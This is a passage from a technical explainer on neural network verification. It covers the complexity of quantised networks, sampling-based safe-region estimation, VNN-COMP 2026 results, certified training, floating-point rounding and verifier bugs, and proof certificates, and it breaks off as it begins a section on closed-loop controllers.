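### Quantised networks

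Many devices run quantised networks, which save memory and energy by storing weights and intermediate values as whole numbers of a few bits, often eight. Such a network has only finitely many possible inputs, which might seem to make verification easier.

*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) reached the opposite conclusion, proving that the problem is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP and is probably much larger. A typical PSPACE problem is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game with a given number of moves.

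Two features of the theorem limit what it implies. First, the safety property can refer to individual bits of an output. It can require, for example, that the last bit be 0, which linear inequalities cannot express directly. Second, the problem specifies the number of bits per value in binary, so 20 binary digits are enough to specify values a million bits long. The proof uses this to store an exponentially large table in the value of a single neuron.

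Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) show in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that the problem is NP-complete at fixed precision, as it is for ordinary ReLU networks. It is in NP because a counterexample has a limited number of bits per input, so it is always short. They say that the earlier theorem has been widely misunderstood, and attribute the increase in complexity to PSPACE to the richer language for safety properties, not to quantisation. But they also prove that the problem stays NP-complete at fixed precision even when properties refer to individual bits. The increase must therefore also depend on the enormous bit-widths, which real hardware does not have.

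In practice, quantised networks can still be hard to verify with the methods of Sections 3 and 4. Rounding turns each ReLU from two straight pieces into a staircase, and the number of steps can double with every extra bit. Henzinger and colleagues point out that all these steps make linear programming methods extremely inefficient. They instead translated the network into logical formulas about bits, and made this approach up to three orders of magnitude faster by simplifying the formulas before solving them.

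### How much of the input space is unsafe?

A network with one tiny fault gets the same "unsafe" verdict as a network that fails almost everywhere. Measuring the unsafe share of the admissible set would distinguish them, but this is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the assignments that satisfy a formula. Such a count also shows whether any satisfying assignment exists, so counting is at least as hard as 3-SAT, and probably harder. An approximate count doesn't avoid the difficulty, because an estimate within any fixed factor still has to distinguish zero from one.

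One exact method repeatedly halves the admissible set, running a complete verifier on each box, until every box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, by Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, replaces the verifier with random tests. Their program, ε-ProVe, tests n random inputs in a box. If all are safe or all are unsafe, it labels the box accordingly. Otherwise it halves the box and repeats, stopping when the sides reach a chosen length ε.

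If more than a fraction 1 − R of a box's volume is unsafe, a random input misses the unsafe part with probability below R, and n independent inputs all miss it with probability below R^n. With R = 0.995 and n = 3,500, R^n is about 2 in 100 million. With 10,000 boxes, the chance that any of them is wrongly labelled is still below 0.1%. So with 99.9% confidence, at most 0.5% of the volume of each "safe" box is unsafe.

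On a small network with two inputs, the exact method took 234 minutes and found that 79.1% of the inputs were safe. ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds and gave 78.5%. For property 2 on one of the aircraft networks, ε-ProVe took about 27 seconds to find 2,462 safe boxes covering 97.47% of the admissible set. The safe share estimated from a million random tests was 99.25%, but such tests do not show where the safe inputs are.

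ε-ProVe gains this speed by giving up soundness. A sample of 3,500 inputs would miss the narrow spike in Section 1 about 97% of the time, and ε-ProVe would then label the whole range safe. The statistical guarantee would still hold, because it allows up to 0.5% of the range to be unsafe. Like any guarantee from random tests, it does not protect against an adversary who chooses the inputs.

Marzari and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the share of safe inputs that the boxes cover. If the safe set divides into boxes whose sides are all at least kε, the program finds at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of it. With five inputs (d = 5), that is 33% when k = 10 and 90% when k = 100. But the bound holds only if ε^d, the volume of the smallest permitted box, exceeds 1 − R. With R = 0.995, every box must fill more than 0.5% of the admissible set, so there must be fewer than 200 boxes. The aircraft run returned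 2,462, so the bound does not apply to it. The figure of 97.47% is consistent with the random tests, but no theorem guarantees it.

### Cases that are tractable

Limiting the number of unstable neurons makes verification easier. If there are k of them, a verifier can check all 2^k linear cases, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in k. Small admissible sets are easier partly because fewer neurons can switch within them.

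The problem is also easier if no weight is negative, because the output then never falls when an input rises. Its maximum over a box is at the corner where every input is highest, so running the network once at that corner finds the maximum.

A weaker condition is that only the weights after the first hidden layer are non-negative. The network is then input-convex, meaning that its output bends only upwards as the inputs vary. A linear program with the conditions h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z for every ReLU finds the exact minimum. Lowering any h never raises the output, so the minimum is reached with every h at its true value. The maximum is at one of the box's 2^d corners. The running example is input-convex, and running it at the four corners of the square gives 2, 2, 0 and 0, which proves that y never exceeds 2 there. A network with five inputs needs only 32 runs, however deep it is. With many inputs,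 finding the maximum is NP-hard again, because the maximum-cut network from the last section is also input-convex.

Froese and colleagues find a similar pattern for the Lipschitz constant of input-convex networks. If distance is the sum of the changes in all inputs, 2d linear programs are enough. If it is the largest change in any one input, as in local robustness, their method needs 2^d of them. For Euclidean distance and one hidden layer, they also give a randomised approximation. It replaces the n neurons with roughly d log d/ε² others that compute almost the same function, where ε is the permitted error, and then enumerates the regions of this smaller network. The exponential part of the running time depends on d and ε, but not on n.

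### Why trained networks may be easier

None of these conditions describes the aircraft networks. Verifiers handle them quickly anyway, and no theorem fully explains why.

Part of the answer is probably the margin between the network's output and its limit. In the 3-SAT networks, every clause affects the result, and the limit falls between two values that the usual relaxations can't distinguish. If a trained network's output stays far below its limit over most of the admissible set, loose bounds are enough there, and the search only has to examine the few places where the output comes close to the limit. Training a network on a relaxation's bounds, as in Section 3, deliberately widens this margin.

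Soltanalian lists such margins, along with monotonicity and a limited number of unstable neurons, among the conditions that keep fast exact verification possible. Froese and colleagues, however, consider it unclear which natural assumptions would keep the number of regions small and whether networks trained on real data satisfy them. They suggest using training methods or architectures that guarantee efficient verification from the start.

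## How large a network can be verified in 2026?

Whether a proof succeeds depends less on the number of parameters (weights and biases) than on the property being proved, the range of inputs and how the network was trained, so there is no single size limit. In the 2026 competition, the best verifier settled every question about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 questions about vision transformers nearly 2,000 times smaller.

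### The rules of the competition

Ladner and colleagues list thirteen programs that entered the competition in 2026. The regular track had 3,373 questions in 24 sets, covering 467 networks. Whoever proposes a set chooses the time limit for each question, and the limits for one set should total no more than six hours. Programs had 20 seconds per question for some small sentence classifiers and an average of 20 minutes per question for the network with 138 million parameters.

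Each team chose one of three types of rented computer that cost the same. Ten teams chose a machine with one graphics processor and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. The results therefore show what verifiers can do within minutes on modest hardware. They can sometimes do more with more time, as with the drone controller in Section 4, which took 29 hours to verify.

Each correct answer earned 10 points, and each wrong answer lost 150. The organisers then rescaled the points to give the best program on each set 100, so a set of 12 questions counted as much as a set of 1,080. Scores can differ sharply from the number of questions solved. For example, NeuralSAT settled 89% of the largest set but scored zero on it because the organisers penalised 86 of its other answers.

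### The results

The table shows, for five of the programs, how many questions in the regular track each one settled by proving the property or finding a valid counterexample.

| Program | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total | Share of 3,373 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 78% |
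| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 46% |

α,β-CROWN failed to settle 209 questions, and 206 of them concern image recognition, where the input consists of hundreds or thousands of pixel values.

Vibecheck came second in its first year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines most of the methods from Sections 2 to 4, including zonotopes, star sets, adjustable slopes and mixed-integer programming, with a branch-and-bound search that runs on a graphics processor. Wehbe and Bak also work on an older verifier, nnenum, which settled 1,378 questions in the same competition, though it ran on fewer sets and without a graphics processor. Evidently, a coding agent can now help build a verifier that nearly matches one based on years of published research.

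Konstantin Kaulen wrote SuperSimple, which never splits a problem into cases, to test how well basic methods work. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so more elaborate methods help mainly with proofs. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of elaborate methods, because the makers of several sets of image problems removed those that plain linear bounds could prove.

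SuperSimple's total also depends heavily on one set of 1,080 questions, almost a third of the track, about sentence classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. SuperSimple got 823 of its 1,551 answers from this set. Without it, SuperSimple's share of questions answered falls from 46% to 32%, while α,β-CROWN's falls only from 94% to 91%.

These shares don't predict how a verifier will perform on a new network, because most of the sets had appeared in earlier years and teams could tune their programs to them. Ladner and colleagues list reducing this tuning as one idea for future competitions.

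### Comparing 2025 with 2026

α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 questions in the regular track of the previous competition, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). The increase to 3,164 is not a measure of progress, because the track grew from 16 sets to 24. As a share of all questions, the result fell from 95.4% to 93.8%.

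The regular track included different sets of questions in 2026, so that fall doesn't mean the program got worse. The teams vote on which sets belong in the track, and seven sets moved into it from 2025's separate extended track, including the one about vision transformers. An eighth set was new and deliberately difficult. On the 16 kinds of question that both years' regular tracks included, α,β-CROWN's share rose from 95.4% to 96.5%. Most of that gain came from one set of image classifiers, where it settled 129 of 200 questions in 2025 and 160 in 2026.

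Even this comparison is approximate, because the properties in a set can change. In the set about the remaining life of aircraft components, for example, 39 of the 62 properties held in 2025 and 45 in 2026.

Scores are even harder to compare, since they depend on the other entrants and on the rules for counterexamples. In 2025 a program called NNV reported 190 proofs on the same image set, which reduced α,β-CROWN's score there to 68. The organisers then recalculated the results without rerunning either program, accepting counterexamples that missed the unsafe region by up to a millionth. NNV lost 19 of its proofs, and α,β-CROWN's score rose to 100. The rules for such borderline cases changed again in 2026.

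### Why the parameter count misleads

The table compares six sets from 2026, ordered by network size. PyRAT's results help show which sets were hard for a strong program that did not win.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Settled by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 15 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
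| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 119 |
| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 70 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 | 8 |

VGGNet16 is by far the largest network in the competition, but each question about it covers only small changes to one image. Some questions allow a single pixel value to change, and others allow all 150,528 to change by a limited amount. In this type of network, each neuron in the early layers depends on only a small patch of the image, so changing one value leaves most of those neurons unchanged. Even when every value can change, a tight enough limit keeps most neurons on the same side of zero. The 18 proofs don't establish how the network classifies other images.

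The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, but many of them are zero. James Ferlez, who proposed this set of networks, stored each one in a standard format that most verifiers can read, and this format adds many zero weights. The networks also have only two inputs, so a verifier can split the admissible set efficiently.

The control networks are tiny, but their properties cover wide ranges of inputs. For example, a safety certificate is a network meant to show that a controller keeps a system within its limits, and the verifier has to check it for every state in a bounded region. For these certificates, SuperSimple found all six violations but could not prove any of the six properties that hold. By contrast, it proved 120 properties of malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters, one fewer than α,β-CROWN.

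The drone network has only 275 parameters. The task is to check whether a controller keeps the drone stable from every state in a ring-shaped region. PyRAT proved none of the 68 properties that hold, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved them all, with an average time limit of about half a minute. Specialised search methods, such as the clipping in Section 4, can make a large difference on problems of this kind.

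### What makes a question hard

For ReLU networks, the number of unstable neurons matters more than the total number, because only unstable neurons loosen the bounds. They are also the only neurons that need splitting, as Davis and colleagues describe.

A set called Relusplitter tests this directly. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen take a network and a property, then build a second network that computes the same function but has more unstable neurons. A simple example shows how this is possible. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z always lies between 1 and 3, so that the neuron outputs z. One can replace it with

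2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

which also equals z but contains two unstable neurons. When z is 2, the triangle relaxation now allows any output between 1.5 and 2.5. The function, the inputs and the property are the same as before, yet the proof is harder. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 questions in this set, which includes some original networks for comparison. PyRAT settled 94 and SuperSimple 52.

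A wider input range usually makes more neurons unstable. In the running example, if the first sensor reading stays within 0.1 of 0.4 and the second within 0.1 of 0, both pre-activations lie between 0.2 and 0.6. Both neurons are then always on, so y equals 2·x1 and the linear bound is exact. Over the whole square, both neurons are unstable and the bound is too high.

Errors in the limits also grow with depth, so a neuron in a late layer whose true range is 0.1 to 2 might have a computed range of −1 to 3. The verifier must then treat it as unstable even though it is always on.

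Having few inputs helps, because the verifier can then split the admissible set instead of the neurons.

The type of activation also matters. A verifier can split a ReLU's range into two straight pieces, but a smooth function stays curved however often its range is split, although the remaining error shrinks. One set of 69 questions concerns networks that predict how to operate a power grid, and the formulas that check the predictions contain sines, cosines and squares. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the questions and PyRAT settled 40.

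Some traffic-sign classifiers use a function that jumps between −1 and 1. No program proved any of the 45 properties of these networks. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them, so at most nine can hold.

Vision transformers combine several of these difficulties. Their attention layers multiply pairs of values that both depend on the image, and a function called softmax turns the results into shares that add up to 1. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the set, reduced the transformers to two or three layers and simplified one component to make verification feasible. These networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. In each question, every pixel value can change by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255.

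The team had removed images that were easy to verify and those for which an attack succeeded, so the result of 123 out of 200 is not the share of images for which the transformers are robust. A program called ACT answered "safe" to all 200 questions, but a wrong answer would be hard to detect because the known counterexamples were gone.

### Training a network to be verifiable

A designer who can still change the weights can make verification much easier through certified training, which includes the verifier's bounds in the training objective. For an image classifier, a margin is the score of the correct class minus that of a competing class. The classification is robust if every margin stays positive for all permitted changes to the image.

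Training minimises a loss, a number that is large when the network performs badly. With two classes and margin m, a common loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). Ordinary training uses the margin at the image itself. Adversarial training uses the smallest margin that an attack can find nearby, while certified training uses a lower bound on the margin, computed by interval bound propagation. The table shows an invented example in which these margins differ.

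| Where the margin comes from | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The image itself | 2 | 0.13 |
| The worst input an attack found | 1 | 0.31 |
| The true minimum | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| The interval lower bound | −2 | 2.13 |

The true worst loss lies between the loss found by the attack and the higher loss computed from the intervals. Minimising the interval loss raises the lower bound, and once that bound is positive, the intervals prove the image robust. Although tighter bounds exist, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that training methods based on intervals currently give the best results.

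The interval loss can be so severe that the network learns little else. The original method of Gowal and colleagues therefore starts with the ordinary loss and gradually shifts to the interval loss, while slowly enlarging the permitted changes. A later method, MTL-IBP, mixes the interval loss with the loss from an attack:

λ · (interval loss) + (1 − λ) · (attack loss).

In the example, λ = 0.1 gives 0.49, close to the true worst loss of 0.47. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) proves that the mixture covers the whole range between the two losses as λ goes from 0 to 1. Another method, SABR, computes intervals only for a small box around the input the attack found.

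Neither loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the true worst loss. This does not affect the soundness of the final guarantee, because a separate verifier checks the network after training.

### The cost in accuracy

For the new set in the 2026 competition, Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP and tried to verify each on 10,000 test images. Standard accuracy is the share of unchanged images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that no permitted change alters the answer. A radius of 2/255 means that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change by up to 2. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes, and TinyImageNet has 200.

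| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

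Kaulen and colleagues say that networks from certified training generally classify unchanged images far less accurately than ordinary ones. Accuracy falls steeply as the radius grows. The normal network for a radius of 8/255 misclassifies 43% of unchanged CIFAR-10 images, compared with 16% for a radius of 2/255, and its certified accuracy is still only about half that of the 2/255 network.

Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 reached the 1,000-second time limit without an answer, using more than 800 hours of computing. These timeouts make it uncertain which network is more robust. If every unanswered case at 2/255 were safe, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the normal one 72.6%. The wide network may therefore be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower.

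The networks for the larger radius timed out less often, although a wider input range normally makes verification harder. This is probably because their training put more emphasis on the interval bounds, which made the networks less accurate but easier to verify.

Kaulen chose the 60 competition questions to include hard cases, and 18 of the 60 had previously timed out. Within a time limit that averaged six minutes, α,β-CROWN settled 38 questions and Vibecheck settled 33. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples but no proofs, so even networks trained with intervals can need an extensive search.

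Researchers usually report one version of each training method, which hides the trade-off between standard and certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues instead tried 300 combinations of settings for each method and kept those where neither accuracy could improve without lowering the other. At a radius of 2/255, SABR was generally best for standard accuracy, while MTL-IBP reached the highest certified accuracy by a small margin. At 8/255, all four main methods performed about equally well, including the original 2018 method, so progress at this radius has largely stalled.

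The published accuracies are also somewhat too high, because many researchers tune their settings on the same images they later use to measure accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues did this in their main experiments to allow comparison with earlier work. When they tuned on separate images, every method they tested on CIFAR-10 did worse. The six networks in the table come from the same line of work, so their accuracies may be too high as well.

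Allowing more time for verification brought little benefit in these comparisons. For the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, reducing the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds cut the total time from 1,311 hours to 208 without changing which settings came out best. Kaulen and colleagues therefore argue that certified training should aim for networks that are quick to verify, rather than rely on longer time limits to prove a few more images robust.

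## Can a "safe" verdict be trusted on the machine that runs the network?

A "safe" verdict usually applies to the network as computed with exact arithmetic. The machine that runs the network rounds its results, so its output can differ from the exact one. Engineers can allow for this with a safety margin. The verifier can also have a bug that makes it return "safe" when a counterexample exists. To help catch such errors, the verifier can write out its proof for a simpler program to check.

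### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits: about 7 decimal digits in the 32-bit format and 16 in the 64-bit format. The processor rounds after each addition, so the total can depend on the order. In 64-bit arithmetic,

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6.

If outputs above 0.6 are forbidden, the first order gives an unsafe output and the second a safe one.

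The error can be much larger when big numbers cancel. The 64-bit format cannot store 2^53 + 1 and rounds it to 2^53. Working from left to right, a computer gets 0 for 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, but the correct answer, 1, for 2^53 − 2^53 + 1. The result also depends on the number format. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

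A neuron in a large layer adds up thousands of products. A single processor core might add them one after another, while a graphics processor splits the sum among many cores and then combines the partial results. The split depends on the hardware, the software library and even the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). On some systems the order of addition also varies from run to run, so the same machine can give two different outputs for the same input.

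### When the verifier and the machine disagree

Researchers have known since at least 2021 that such differences can undermine verification. According to Szász and colleagues, an attack that Jia and Rinard published that year worked only if the verifier and the deployed network used different numerical precision. Another 2021 attack, by Zombori and colleagues, exploited rounding errors in the verifier's optimisation software.

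Szász and colleagues showed that the disagreement can be extreme. They modified a classifier of handwritten digits so that its behaviour depends on the precision or the order of addition. The table gives the accuracy of one modified network on ordinary test images, with the same weights in every row.

| Software library | Processor | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Ordinary | 0.11% | 0.11% |
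| PyTorch | Graphics | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux | Ordinary | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux | Graphics | 0.11% | 98.11% |

They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images. A configuration passed if it declared none of the images robust. All ten passed on the network in the table. Six failed on a second network, which misbehaved in only one of the eight environments. All ten failed on a network that works at one precision and misclassifies almost everything at another.

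All ten also failed on a fourth network, but this is weaker evidence because the network behaved normally in all eight environments. It would misbehave only under orders of addition that none of those environments used.

Since Szász and colleagues designed these networks to mislead verifiers, the results aren't evidence that ordinary training produces anything similar. The risk is greatest when the network comes from a supplier who might want to hide something. In an ordinary network, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter only if the output comes very close to its limit.

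Such close cases do occur. In *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, Wu (2025) wrote that some inputs in the competition were valid counterexamples on one type of hardware but not on another.

### Allowing for rounding

One remedy is outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. For 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, the addition gives a range from 2^53 to 2^53 + 2, and the subtraction turns this into 0 to 2. This range contains both the exact answer, 1, and the 0 that a computer would return.

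Outward rounding gives the verifier a range that always contains the exact answer, but the range is guaranteed to contain the machine's answer only if both add in the same order. If the verifier computes 2^53 − 2^53 + 1, no rounding occurs and its range contains only 1, but a machine that computes 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 returns 0. Szász and colleagues prove that the machine's answer can fall outside the range with any fixed rounding rule, and that symbolic methods such as CROWN and zonotopes have the same weakness.

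PyRAT's developers describe it as sound under floating-point arithmetic, but in 2026 they limited that claim to ordinary processors, according to Ladner and colleagues. The restriction matters because PyRAT competed that year on a machine with a graphics processor. Kaulen and colleagues list it on a machine without one in 2025. Szász and colleagues did not test PyRAT.

If the order of addition is unknown, the verifier could search for the order that gives the most extreme result. Szász and colleagues suspect that this search is NP-hard, and show that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find that order. They expect verifying deployed networks to take an impractical amount of computation without strong assumptions about the environment.

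A valid margin doesn't require the exact worst order, however. A standard result of numerical analysis is that adding n numbers in any order gives an error of at most about

(n − 1) · u · (|a1| + … + |an|),

where u is 2^−24 for 32-bit arithmetic and 2^−53 for 64-bit arithmetic. A verifier can widen each neuron's range by this amount, and by a little more to cover the rounding of the products. This takes little extra computation, but it loosens the bounds. For a neuron that adds 1,000 products, each no larger than 1, the margin is about 0.06 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 10^−10 in 64-bit arithmetic. Later layers can magnify the error, so the verifier has to widen the ranges at every layer. It also has to know the machine's precision, since some graphics processors save time by keeping fewer digits.

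The running example needs almost no margin for rounding error. It performs three additions or subtractions, and in 32-bit arithmetic each is off by at most about 0.00000012. The true maximum of y is 2, so the computed command never exceeds 2.0000004, far below the limit of 2.5.

The alternative is to verify the deployed arithmetic itself. If the machine always adds in a known order, the verifier can use the same order, precision and rounding, and outward rounding then covers the machine's actual output. But changing the library or the batch size can invalidate the proof. The quantised networks of Section 7 avoid this problem because whole numbers have the same sum in any order, unless a result becomes too large to store.

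### Counterexamples near the limit

Rounding also complicates the rules of the annual competition. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the property being checked, so one program could prove the original property while another found a counterexample that violated only the relaxed version, and both would count as correct.

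In 2026 the input had to lie exactly within the admissible set. The organisers then ran the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program, on the ordinary processor of the machine type that the team had chosen. Suppose that outputs of 2.5 or more are unsafe:

- If the output is 2.6, the counterexample is correct, and any program that answered "safe" loses 150 points.
- If the output is 2.49995, it misses the unsafe region by less than the tolerance of 10^−4. The counterexample earns full points, but it does not count against a "safe" verdict.
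- If the output is 2.4, the counterexample is invalid and its own team loses 150 points.

The tolerance protects verifiers from penalties for small rounding differences, but it is 100 times as wide as the one the organisers used to recalculate the 2025 results. The fixed software makes the decisions reproducible, but it can't show whether a borderline input violates the property in exact arithmetic, because the reference program also rounds.

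### Bugs in verifiers

A bug can cause a much larger error than rounding does, and it can go unnoticed for a long time. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs of every property in the vision transformer set. No other program could contradict it, as was also the case with ACT's verdicts on vision transformers in 2026. *SoundnessBench* reports that Marabou's proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

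Questions with known answers make such bugs easier to find. Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU set translates 100 random 3-SAT formulas, each with between 2 and 100 variables, into networks with one hidden layer. Half of the formulas are satisfiable, so exactly half of the networks are unsafe. In 2026 four programs, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, answered all 100 questions correctly.

The SAT ReLU networks use only one simple architecture, so they cannot reveal bugs in the code for other types of layer. The original *SoundnessBench* collection, with the planted counterexamples described in Section 1, covers more kinds of network, including transformers and networks with smooth activation functions. It also includes ordinary questions without planted counterexamples, so that developers cannot assume every property is false.

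Three of the four verifiers tested on the collection gave wrong "safe" verdicts. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29, on two transformers and one network with tanh activations. Its developers suspected that its link to an external solver was at fault, but the exact cause remained unknown. The 2024 version gave none, though it no longer supported transformers.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on networks with average pooling, a step that replaces each small window of an image with its average. On two of these networks, both programs "proved" all ten false properties when they split on neurons. They relied on the same library, auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the window always moves by its own width. When it moved by a different distance, the library silently computed bounds for the wrong calculation. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

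This case also shows that agreement between verifiers can be weak evidence, because two programs that share a library can make the same mistake. SuperSimple used auto_LiRPA in 2026 too.

ACT includes a self-test that takes little compute. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results lie within the bounds ACT has computed. A value outside the bounds reveals a bug, but passing the test doesn't prove there are none, as Dijkstra pointed out about testing in general.

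### Wrong answers in 2026

The organisers penalised 1,135 answers in the regular track of the 2026 competition. Their table counts wrong "safe" verdicts, the more serious mistake, together with invalid or missing counterexamples. The programs' descriptions and the results for each set partly show which penalties were for which kind of mistake.

| Program | Penalties | Likely nature |
|---|---|---|
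| Agate | 955 | Mostly invalid counterexamples |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | Unclear; 86 concern sentence classifiers |
| nnenum | 58 | Unclear; 54 concern sentence classifiers |
| SuperSimple | 14 | Unclear; all in SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | At least two invalid counterexamples |
| SobolBox | 2 | Probably wrong "safe" verdicts |
| CORA | 1 | Unclear; in SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | Unclear; in the 2026 SoundnessBench set |

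The other five programs, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, received no penalties.

Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples, and the organisers accepted none of them. ACT received three penalties on the aircraft networks, where 47 properties fail. It found valid counterexamples to 46 of those, so at least two of the penalties seem to concern properties that hold. ACT must have answered "unsafe" for these, since "safe" would have been correct.

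SobolBox estimates the range of outputs from samples and answers "safe" if this range avoids the unsafe region, which proves nothing. Its developer describes these verdicts as unsound. The organisers still counted 204 of them as correct, because a "safe" verdict loses points only if another program finds a valid counterexample. In a set about image generation, at least one accepted verdict concerned a property that α,β-CROWN could not prove. The number of penalties therefore doesn't measure how many "safe" verdicts lack a valid proof.

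Ladner and colleagues say future competitions may use the known answers where they exist. In 2026, even the sets designed to test soundness relied on another program to find the counterexample.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can make its "safe" verdicts easier to trust by writing out a proof. The method uses Farkas' lemma, which says that if a list of linear inequalities has no solution, you can multiply them by suitable non-negative numbers and add them up to get an impossible statement, such as 0 ≤ −1. The multipliers then prove that no solution exists.

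In the running example, branch and bound closed three cases. To prove them safe, assume in each case that y is at least 2.5 and derive a contradiction:

| Case | Inequalities and their multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| h1 off | 1 × (h2 − x1/2 + x2/2 ≤ 1), 1/2 × (x1 ≤ 1), 1/2 × (−x2 ≤ 1), 1 × (−h2 ≤ −2.5) | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
| h1 on, h2 on | 2 × (x1 ≤ 1), 1 × (−2·x1 ≤ −2.5) | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
| h1 on, h2 off | 1 × (x1 ≤ 1), 1 × (x2 ≤ 1), 1 × (−x1 − x2 ≤ −2.5) | 0 ≤ −0.5 |

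The first inequality in the top row is the upper line for h2 from Section 3. The others are the sensor limits and the assumption that y is at least 2.5.

An independent checker confirms that the three cases cover every possibility, that each inequality follows from the network's weights or the limits on its inputs, and that the sums are correct. These checks don't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. The checker can use exact fractions, so rounding in the verifier no longer matters. It is also much simpler than a verifier, and someone could prove it correct with a proof assistant such as Lean.

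The multipliers don't have to be perfect. If the verifier outputs 0.499 instead of 1/2 in the top row, the sum becomes

−0.001·x1 + 0.001·x2 ≤ −0.502.

The left-hand side is never below −0.002 for admissible inputs, so this is still impossible. A fast verifier can therefore search in 32-bit arithmetic on a graphics processor and leave the exact calculation to the checker.

The proofs' size and checking time depend mainly on the number of closed cases, since each needs its own multipliers. Reluplex needed 1.5 million splits for property 1 of the aircraft networks, which implies at least as many closed cases. If each case needed one 8-byte number for each of the 300 ReLUs, the proofs would take up about 3.6 gigabytes. The limits on the neurons need proofs too, because the upper line in the top row is valid only if h2's pre-activation stays between −2 and 2. Checking can still take less time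 than the search, because the checker skips failed attacks and bounds that closed no case. For some safe networks, though, every proof may be extremely long (Section 6).

Proof production is not yet standard. *SoundnessBench* notes that an early method, published by Isac and colleagues in 2022, works with only one verifier. Ladner and colleagues cite newer work, including a 2026 paper by members of the NeuralSAT team on generating and checking proofs, and describe requiring proofs for "safe" verdicts in the competition as a long-term goal.

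A proof can be correct but apply to a different network from the one in the file. If a checker made the same assumption about average pooling as auto_LiRPA, it would accept the same false proofs, so it has to interpret the network file correctly and independently. A proof in exact fractions also doesn't account for rounding on the machine that runs the network. To cover rounding, the verifier has to prove a slightly stricter limit. For example, if rounding can change the command y by at most 0.001, a proof that y never exceeds 2.499 in exact arithmetic guarantees that it never exceeds 2.5 on the machine.

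## What if the network acts many times in a row?

The proofs so far cover a single run of the network, but a controller runs repeatedly, and each action changes its next input. Suppose the command y in the running example is a right turn in degrees, and the network issues a command ten times a second. The network is safe in the sense of Section 1, because y never exceeds 2.5. But if the readings stay at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, y is 2 every time, and 45 commands that are each harmless on their own turn the vehicle 90 degrees in 4.5 seconds, which can cause a collision.

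### The closed loop

Let x be the state of the whole system, such as the positions and speeds of all the vehicles. The network chooses the action f(x), and the system moves to the state

x′ = F(x, f(x)),

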